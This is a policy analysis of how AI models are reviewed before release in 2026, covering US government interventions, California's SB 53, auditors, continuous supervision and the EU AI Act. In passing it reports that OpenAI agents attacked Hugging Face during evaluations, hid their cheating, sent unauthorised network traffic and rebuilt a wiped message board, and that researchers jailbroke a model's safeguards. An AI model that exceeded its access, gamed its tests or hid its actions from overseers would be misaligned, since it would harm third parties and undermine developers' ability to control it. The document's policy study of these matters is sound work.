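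Private auditors can hire quickly and pay market salaries, but a company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one. Today it doesn't even need a lenient one, because AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and then disregard what they find, AP reports. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would require developers to have a government-licensed auditor but not to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, though the federation concedes that an extra assessor adds time and cost. But the Defense Department funds much of their work and may want to use the models they assess, so they would not be independent of it.

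Automated evaluation, in which software or another AI model runs the tests, seems to be the quickest way to ease the shortage. If it made each evaluator's hour five times as productive, the imaginary agency could examine all sixty models and find 86 per cent of the dangers. This gain would apply to tests that people already know how to write. However, the best automated examiners would probably run on models from the companies under examination, and a model may share the blind spots of the one it is checking. Automated tests can also measure the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told AP that earlier methods would check whether an agent had booked the right flight but not the steps it took, so they could miss a huge mistake along the way. Software can flag suspicious steps in thousands of transcripts, but the agency still needs experts who can read them and decide whether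 to refuse a model.

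## The United States review of models before release in 2026

American law doesn't require AI companies to get approval before releasing a model. Yet three times between April and July 2026, the government kept leading models from customers their developers wanted to serve, once with an objection, once with a legal order and once with a request. The companies complied each time, though only the order clearly had legal force.

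### The objection to wider access for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April. The model could reportedly find and exploit flaws in a wide range of important software, so the company did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared a version with selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, to help them secure their own systems. The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to let more organisations into the programme.

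The evidence for the objection comes from anonymous sources. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, cite an administration official who said the plan covered roughly 70 companies and organisations. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, gives the figure as 120. Both figures could be right if about 50 organisations already had the model.

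The AI commentator Zvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, wrote that the White House had "ordered" Anthropic not to expand access, but the news reports support only the claim that it "opposed" the expansion. Zvi doubted that the White House had any legal say in the matter, and noted that Anthropic honoured the refusal anyway. He also wondered whether security was the real motive, because the European Union had been pressing Anthropic to give important European firms access.

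### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. The first was to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and similar tasks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

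The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, though people often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer.

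Only cyber capability makes a model "covered". A model that could help a small group start an epidemic would not qualify on that ground, though it might still qualify because a model very capable in biology may well be good at hacking too. But the order doesn't require anyone to measure the biological danger. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, works on biological weapons risks under separate voluntary agreements with developers.

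The order also doesn't specify what happens when the 30 days run out. Presumably the company may release the model, since the review was voluntary. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, De Mooy (2026) proposes an explicit rule that a model could be released when the time expired unless officials invoked a specific legal power and stated their basis. This would protect companies from endless delay. Unlike a strict gate, which would hold a model back until it was approved, it would also allow the release of a dangerous model whenever the examiners failed to finish. That is a real possibility for a centre with $10 million a year.

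Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement for new models. A White House official later described this to Axios as a bar on licensing, but it only stops officials from treating the section as a source of licensing power. They keep any power they have under other laws, and they used one such power ten days after Trump signed the order.

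### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners.

Anthropic received an export-control directive on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

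Sources give the length of the shutdown as 18 or 19 days, depending on what they count. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June. Users of Fable waited 19 days, because Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Some American organisations got Mythos back sooner, after the government approved them on 26 June.

Most public information about the reasons for the directive comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards with prompts. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also complained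 that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and there is no official report to check it against. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

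To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about ways round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for official tests. The computing power is another example of a company providing resources to its examiner. Part of this account has independent support. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to a list of conditions.

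### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. The Information reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government wanted a staggered release. OpenAI soon confirmed this in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, which said the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. TheSol preview also said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

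The request came from two White House offices, one that handles cybersecurity and one that handles science policy, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get the model first, and quoted a memo in which Altman said officials were approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that, in practice, OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and got feedback.

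The preview began on 26 June. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved the launch after further testing by CAISI and meetings with company experts who had stayed in Washington. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The White House denied approving anything, and an official said in a statement to Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have been legally free to launch in June and still have chosen to wait until officials were satisfied.

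It isn't clear what the wait achieved. OpenAI's own tests had already shown that the flagship version, Sol, could find the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but couldn't produce a working one, which put it below the company's "critical" level. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing in any case. The news reports mention extra tests and meetings, but not any flaw officials found or change they required.

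### The framework nobody outside may read

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the National Cyber Director's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

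Some details of the framework have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report based on three unnamed sources. They said the framework covers only closed models, and that during the 30-day review companies host the models in secure environments and their own employees may make only limited use of them. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the framework covers only the top models from American developers.

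If the leaks are right, the framework exempts open-weight models, which are the hardest to control after release. This may do little harm while the best American open-weight models are months behind the closed ones, but it would matter much more if they caught up. The limit on employees could prevent some of the harm that models do before release.

The table separates what rests on documents and official statements from what rests on unnamed people.

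| Event | On the record | From unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Anthropic kept the model from the public | The White House objection and the number of organisations affected |
| Fable and Mythos, June | The dates, the ban on foreign nationals and Anthropic's account of the cause | Parts of the struggle inside the government |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | The government's request, which OpenAI confirmed, and the White House denial of any approval | Which offices asked, and that CAISI did the testing |
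| Framework, August | It exists and the White House won't publish it | Which models it covers and how companies must host them |

### Why a voluntary review is hard to refuse

A company has reason to accept a review that delays release by two weeks or a month, because declining could lead to a shutdown with no known end. Anthropic's experience showed that officials can take a model off the market in an afternoon. Emil Michael, vice chair of the president's new task force on AI, has said that the government will likely use export controls again against a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to an October article by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Officials could also label a company a supply-chain risk.

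Companies may take part because of benefits as well as threats. De Mooy points out that a company can advertise that its model completed a government security review. Lawyers also noticed early that the review might bind companies in practice, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form".

In an earlier article, the Cato Institute went further and argued that the Fable episode shows companies will likely face retaliation if they don't submit to tests. The episode doesn't quite support this, because Anthropic had submitted to them. By its own account, it spent weeks before the launch working with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards. Companies learned that taking part did not protect them, which may be worse for the review, because a company has less reason to be candid with its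 examiners if cooperation and refusal can both end in a shutdown.

### Applying the signs of a working gate

One sign that the American review is a working check on releases is that it has burdened companies, even under an administration that favors light regulation. It delayed one flagship model, took another off the market, and obtained a new safeguard that made the product more annoying to use.

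But officials made their most forceful decision, to withdraw Fable, three days after it went on sale. This reflects poorly on the process whether the model's weakness was serious or minor. If it was serious, weeks of testing before release had failed to stop it, and the warning came from another company's researchers, although the mistake could still be corrected because Anthropic held the weights. If it was minor, officials took a product away from hundreds of millions of people for no good reason.

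It is harder to judge whether the decision matched the danger. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government shut down one model and left weaker ones on sale that could do everything in the Amazon report. A defender of the decision could answer that the weaker models had no more dangerous abilities behind their safeguards, while Fable runs on the same model as Mythos, so a small hole in its safeguards might have led to a much larger one. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of the abilities special to Mythos. Test results could settle this dispute, but they aren't public. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers agree that its safeguards, old and new, are "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only Anthropic's account of their view, too.

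CAISI used to publish some of its findings. About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing while agencies implemented the order, according to unnamed people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July was an exception, but in November AP still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Outsiders can therefore see that officials sometimes intervene, but can't tell whether they are targeting the right models.

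### Secrecy and its critics

There are decent arguments for keeping part of the review secret. Semafor's columnist thinks the review's real purpose is to let the government learn before others what new models can do, in attack as well as defence, and any government would want to keep that private. A published benchmark could also end up in a model's training data. Companies, too, are handing over unreleased products that rivals would want to inspect, and the order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property.

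These arguments justify hiding the test questions and some of the results, but not which kinds of ability trigger a review, how many models officials have reviewed or how long the reviews took. De Mooy compares the review with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified, so a company could work out in advance whether the rules applied to it. De Mooy also wants a fixed list of possible outcomes, written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal to another authority, and yearly statistics.

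Secrecy also favours companies that already know the rules. Semafor reported that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and the right has asked for the framework to be published. The large companies may not have sought this advantage, and OpenAI has objected to parts of the process. But newcomers can't prepare for a threshold they aren't allowed to see, which would give established companies some of the control over entry that Stigler thought industries wanted from the state.

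The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access and finds no published criteria for joining them. A bank or security firm that gets a powerful hacking model months before its competitors do can find its own weaknesses sooner, and may win business from those competitors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs. A hospital network or power company could then apply on its merits instead of relying on contacts.

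Cato calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one. The FDA has to tie its decisions to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. Under the 2026 review, officials can act without publishing their reasons, so a company has little to challenge in court. Cato fears that a president could use the same powers to punish a company for the political opinions its chatbot expresses. Although it dislikes approval before release in any form, Cato wants Congress to write a statute with clear limits rather than abolish the review. Anthropic, which thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, also asked for a statutory process on the evening it lost its models.

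### The September commitment and CAISSI's independence

On 29 September leading AI companies joined the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary safety pact, at the White House. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". According to Cato, it is unclear which agency will judge whether companies keep their promises, and the pact sets no thresholds for when a company has broken them. AP reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. Vague promises can still have an effect, though perhaps not the intended one, because officials could treat almost any disagreement as a failure to cooperate.

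Trump has also formally set up a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. It isn't clear how the new body will divide the work with the NSA and the Commerce Department.

The same period was difficult for CAISI, which the government renamed CAISSI. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In May it had the centre take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A replacement director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

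AP quotes concerns that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that a closer connection to the president could bring the centre influence and money, which it lacks. They have a point, given how little the centre's tests seem to have counted in June. But informal reporting is a poor way to gain influence because it leaves no record. If an examiner found a danger and a White House official ignored it, nobody could later establish who knew what. A formal reporting line with written decisions would give the centre the same access to the president and leave a record.

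OpenAI has lobbied to protect the centre and increase its funding. Because the centre examines OpenAI's own models, the company could be hoping for a lenient examiner. It could equally prefer competent technical staff to security officials who might block a launch because of a rumour, which would be reasonable after what happened to Fable.

### Federal bills after the midterm elections

As of December 2026, no federal statute governs the review of models before release. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would come closest to replacing the secret process with public rules. De Mooy describes it as combining transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would not create a licence, since developers could ignore what their auditors recommend. The more modest AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department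 to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

Both bills will lapse if the present Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to start again in the next one.

The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on global problems. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. This looks achievable, since several Republican senators already lead efforts to regulate AI. Overriding Trump's expected veto would be much harder, because it would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House.

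The episode suggests ways to make progress without an override. Whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports may have enough support in both parties to survive a veto. Senators can question nominees for relevant posts and block them. Committees can hold hearings and make company staff answer under oath, for example about unpublished safety test results. They could put similar questions to the officials who run the review and learn what the lawsuit has not revealed.

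Congress could also fund CAISI through a bill that keeps the government running, which a president can't easily veto. The centre could then afford to examine each model for longer. But unless the bill also changed the centre's legal position, companies could still decline its tests and the White House could disregard the results.

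## Disclosure, audit and supervision without a licence

No American state requires a company to get approval before it releases a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain failures. European Union officials have stronger powers. They can question a developer, test its model and order changes, but they don't approve releases either.

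Disclosure, audit and supervision rules can stop a dangerous release even when the company needs no licence. Suppose a company plans to skip a biological test so that it can launch a week earlier. If it has publicly promised to run the test, an engineer can report the broken promise. An outside auditor who checks the company's records will find the result missing, though perhaps months later. An official who follows the company week by week could ask for the result before the launch and delay the launch until the company provides it.

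Most of the laws are too new for anyone to know whether they work this way in practice.

| Law | Main requirement | Applies from | Known results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | January 2026 | First state summary of incidents due in 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Too early |
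| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an outside audit every year | Audits from 2028 | No audit due yet |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a registry for AI auditors | Signed in 2026 | Agencies still setting them up |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, answer officials' questions | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | First requests for information |

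### Turning promises into duties

California's SB 53 has been in force longest of the state laws. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it requires the most of those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

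The law requires each company to follow its own framework but doesn't set a safety standard, and the attorney general can seek penalties for each violation. Before 2026, a company that had promised to test every model for biological risk could quietly skip a test, but now it would be breaking the law. A company can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the change and its reasons.

The obvious criticism is that companies write the rules they have to follow. If one developer promises to test every model with the safeguards removed and another promises "appropriate" testing, the attorney general can enforce the first promise but can do little with the second. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer vague promises.

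AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This has some merit, since customers and researchers can compare published frameworks, and legislators can later make the best practices compulsory. But California made its law harder to update. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the attorney general write rules on key definitions, whereas the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. A state report of November 2026 now proposes that California set baseline standards itself, as described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

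### Learning about accidents

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The office also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, so the state can learn about a model before its release.

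Many alarming failures don't count as critical incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold as deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face killed or injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it unless the agents' efforts to hide their cheating met the test for deception. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to such losses of control.

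A company also has to recognise an incident before it can report one. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The 15 days run from discovery, so the law did not shorten those two months.

The November report would cut the deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline probably wouldn't let officials interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about three days, but it might help them prevent a second one. After OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. An official who already had a report could have asked OpenAI why it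 thought restarting was safe.

The objection that reports arrive after the harm is much stronger for a catastrophic release. Incident reports reduce the risk of such a release only if smaller failures come first and somebody acts on the reports.

Whistleblowers can warn of a problem before anything goes wrong. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves managing these risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Contractors and former employees don't have the same protection, though the November report recommends including them. Including them would matter at a company that hires outside firms to build its test environments, since the people who know about a fault may not be its employees.

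### California's enforcement so far

The public can't yet tell how much companies have reported under SB 53. Incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services won't start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

The attorney general's work is more visible. Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, seeking a court order that would make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face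 Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a serious attempt at enforcement against a company whose industry helps to fund the state. AI drew $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A thoroughly captured state would be unlikely to sue OpenAI.

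The lawsuit is weaker evidence that SB 53 works. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. The competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play some part. Bonta also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations. As the plaintiff, he has an incentive to say so, but if he is right, more than ten months of a transparency law had not given the state the information it needed.

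A release licence might not have helped either, since the harm came from testing. Bonta's case is about how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and he counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents.

### Trust without much verification

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the thinking behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may suffer serious harm. A disclosure law can ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have much of the expertise, so they choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims.

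California adopted this approach after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the "trust but verify" principle. By September 2026 he was asking state agencies how to require both outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

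The argument depends on someone verifying compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to do this, which leaves enforcement dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A careless company might never come to the state's attention if its employees stay quiet.

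Singer and colleagues concede much of this. They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. But they see SB 53 as a critical first step whose results will help legislators write better laws. This defence is reasonable for dangers that give some warning. California responded to the incidents of 2026 within months, although it is hard to credit SB 53 with this, because OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack publicly.

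One contributor to the Carnegie report has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report's argument, but they suggest that the state and the companies recruit from the same small group of experts.

### Auditors and their clients

An audit can check a company's conduct or its model. To check conduct, auditors examine the company's records and interview staff to see whether it kept the promises in its framework. To check the model, testers get access to it and look for dangerous abilities themselves. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that independent assessors do both. A company with a dangerous model could pass an audit of its conduct by faithfully following a poor framework.

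Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its individual models, because a company that launches a flagship model every three months could release four between audits. The auditor might discover a skipped test only after the model had been in use for most of a year. Still, managers are less likely to skip a test if they know that someone will check the records.

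California has started with auditors rather than developers. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up both. The registry may help a company find a competent auditor, but Jefferson Public Radio notes that neither law requires developers to use one, so a company that fears a bad result can choose not to.

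Auditors are also under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026. The admission is persuasive because an auditor gains nothing by casting doubt on its own independence. The pressure doesn't depend on fees, because a tester who needs early access to unreleased models can lose that access by being difficult.

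An auditor may be less willing to challenge a client that is also a large source of income. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. It approved accounts that hid Enron's debts before the company collapsed in 2001.

The November report suggests that California license auditors, with the power to revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. It also suggests that the state consider having officials assign auditors to companies, which is close to the arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Auditors would need sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports. That last duty could matter most, because if an auditor can report a danger only to the client, the client decides what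 to do about it.

The report proposes funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. If California introduced the surcharge while audits are voluntary, it could discourage companies from being audited by making audits more expensive. The surcharge should do much less harm once audits are compulsory.

### Continuous supervision

A supervisor doesn't have to wait for an annual audit or an incident report. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes a system that would work roughly as follows:

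1. The law forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision.
2. The developer sends regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results.
3. Supervisors follow up anything that worries them by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing employees.
4. At first they mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another.
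5. If they find a serious risk, they can delay a launch, require changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

The last step shows that supervision and licensing overlap. Under Wills's proposal, a developer needs permission to operate, but each launch goes ahead unless a supervisor intervenes.

Supervisors can learn about new abilities before a company announces them and can see how it uses its models internally. This is a considerable advantage over a release licence, because much of the trouble in 2026 happened during testing, before release. Bank supervisors already combine routine monitoring with closer examination of a few subjects. A supervisor at OpenAI in May 2026 might have heard about the odd network traffic and asked what was causing it. The supervisor might also have missed its importance, as the engineers did, but would not have been under pressure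 to launch a product.

Wills thinks that supervision suits an industry whose most serious risks are still speculative and whose companies know more than the government does. Officials can build expertise now without imposing rigid rules that soon go out of date. Companies that share information freely can expect lighter oversight, which gives them a reason to cooperate. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, supports using supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

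Whether supervision could work for frontier AI depends heavily on whom the government can hire. Wills accepts that agencies often won't match industry salaries, and hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract good people anyway. That has worked to some extent for Britain's AI Security Institute, but the EU's slow recruitment suggests it isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere.

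Wills also acknowledges that supervisors may act arbitrarily, block useful products, leave companies unsure how to comply and become targets for hackers because of the secrets they hold. Deference to the industry seems the most serious problem for catastrophic risk. Supervisors work alongside the companies and decide for themselves when to intervene, so they have more chances to be lenient than officials who only check filings, and a decision not to ask an awkward question leaves no record. Wills recommends careful institutional design and hiring, which is sensible but not very specific. Rotating supervisors and overlapping their examinations, as some bank regulators do, would make it more concrete.

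Companies can also mislead supervisors by choosing what to show them. No team of officials could read everything a large developer produces, so supervisors would rely on summaries written by the company. But this is an even bigger problem for an agency that receives only a published framework and an occasional incident report, because a supervisor who doubts a summary can demand the underlying test results.

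### The European version

Of the laws now in force, the EU AI Act comes closest to supervision. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model passes the Act's computing threshold. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can now check this work, and if the office finds a serious risk, the Commission can order changes or take the model off the European market.

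The EU also has a partial answer to the complaint that companies write their own standards. Independent experts consulted companies and others, then drafted a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its commitments include reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out in 2025, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

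*From Principles to Rules* proposed a similar combination in 2024. Legislators would set broad principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and regulators would closely oversee how developers applied them. Before deploying a system, a developer might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The AI Office has nothing like that presence. Its safety staff is too small to follow every developer continuously, so it has to choose when to ask questions.

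So far, the only documented use of the new powers is the information requests the office sent in late August. They show that officials were ready to start asking questions within weeks, but not that the answers made any model safer. It is too soon to judge the Commission by its fines. Under another law, the Digital Services Act, it opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. That pace may be tolerable for a social network but is far too slow for AI models, so orders to change or withdraw a model will matter more than fines.

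### A power to stop that someone has tested

Being able to warn about a danger is very different from being able to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while doing so can still change the outcome. The people who hold that power must also answer for failing to use it. SB 53 falls well short of this standard because it lets officials sue developers but not halt a model. The AI Office comes closer, at least in its formal powers.

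Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They want each organisation to publish how often it stopped a system and, more tellingly, how many decisions it changed after somebody challenged them. They also want developers to publish how long each system takes to build and to check. If a company produces a new model every three months and a thorough check takes four, the checkers fall further behind with each release. An outsider could use these figures to judge whether supervision was having any effect without seeing confidential test results.

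California may soon gain the power to order AI shutdowns. Under the November proposal, officials could do so if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once it had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards. The state could also limit how far developers use AI to design its own successors. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend this kind of test, but officials would learn nothing from it about models with published weights.

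Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Unless legislators pass it, California will still have to ask a judge, after an incident, to make the company change.

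## When a leaky regime prevents more than a strict gate

Residual risk is what matters to the public, and a strict gate can easily leave more of it than a leaky regime does, even though on paper the gate keeps every dangerous model within its scope off the market and the leaky regime lets some through by design.

### A hundred dangerous models

Suppose developers would release 100 dangerous models if there were no rules. A strict gate covers 80 and misses the other 20, which come from small firms, foreign developers and people who modify existing models. The licensing agency stops 90 per cent of the 80 if it has enough staff, but only 40 per cent if it has too few. A leaky regime of disclosure, audits and supervision is less demanding for each company, so legislators can apply it to 95 of the models. It stops or corrects 55 per cent of those.

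To turn these counts into residual risk, suppose also that each model that gets through has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If *n* models get through, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^*n*. All the figures are invented.

| Regime | Models stopped | Models that get through | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 100 | 63% |
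| Gate, well staffed | 72 | 28 | 25% |
| Gate, understaffed | 32 | 68 | 50% |
| Leaky regime | 52 | 48 | 38% |
| Leaky regime, half its successes too late | 26 | 74 | 52% |

The gate does better than the leaky regime only if it stops more than about 65 per cent of the models it covers, since 65 per cent of 80 is 52. Under the invented figures given earlier for the five steps of approval, the gate stops only about 51 per cent of the models it covers, so it does worse. Even a gate that made no mistakes would do worse if it covered fewer than 53 of the 100.

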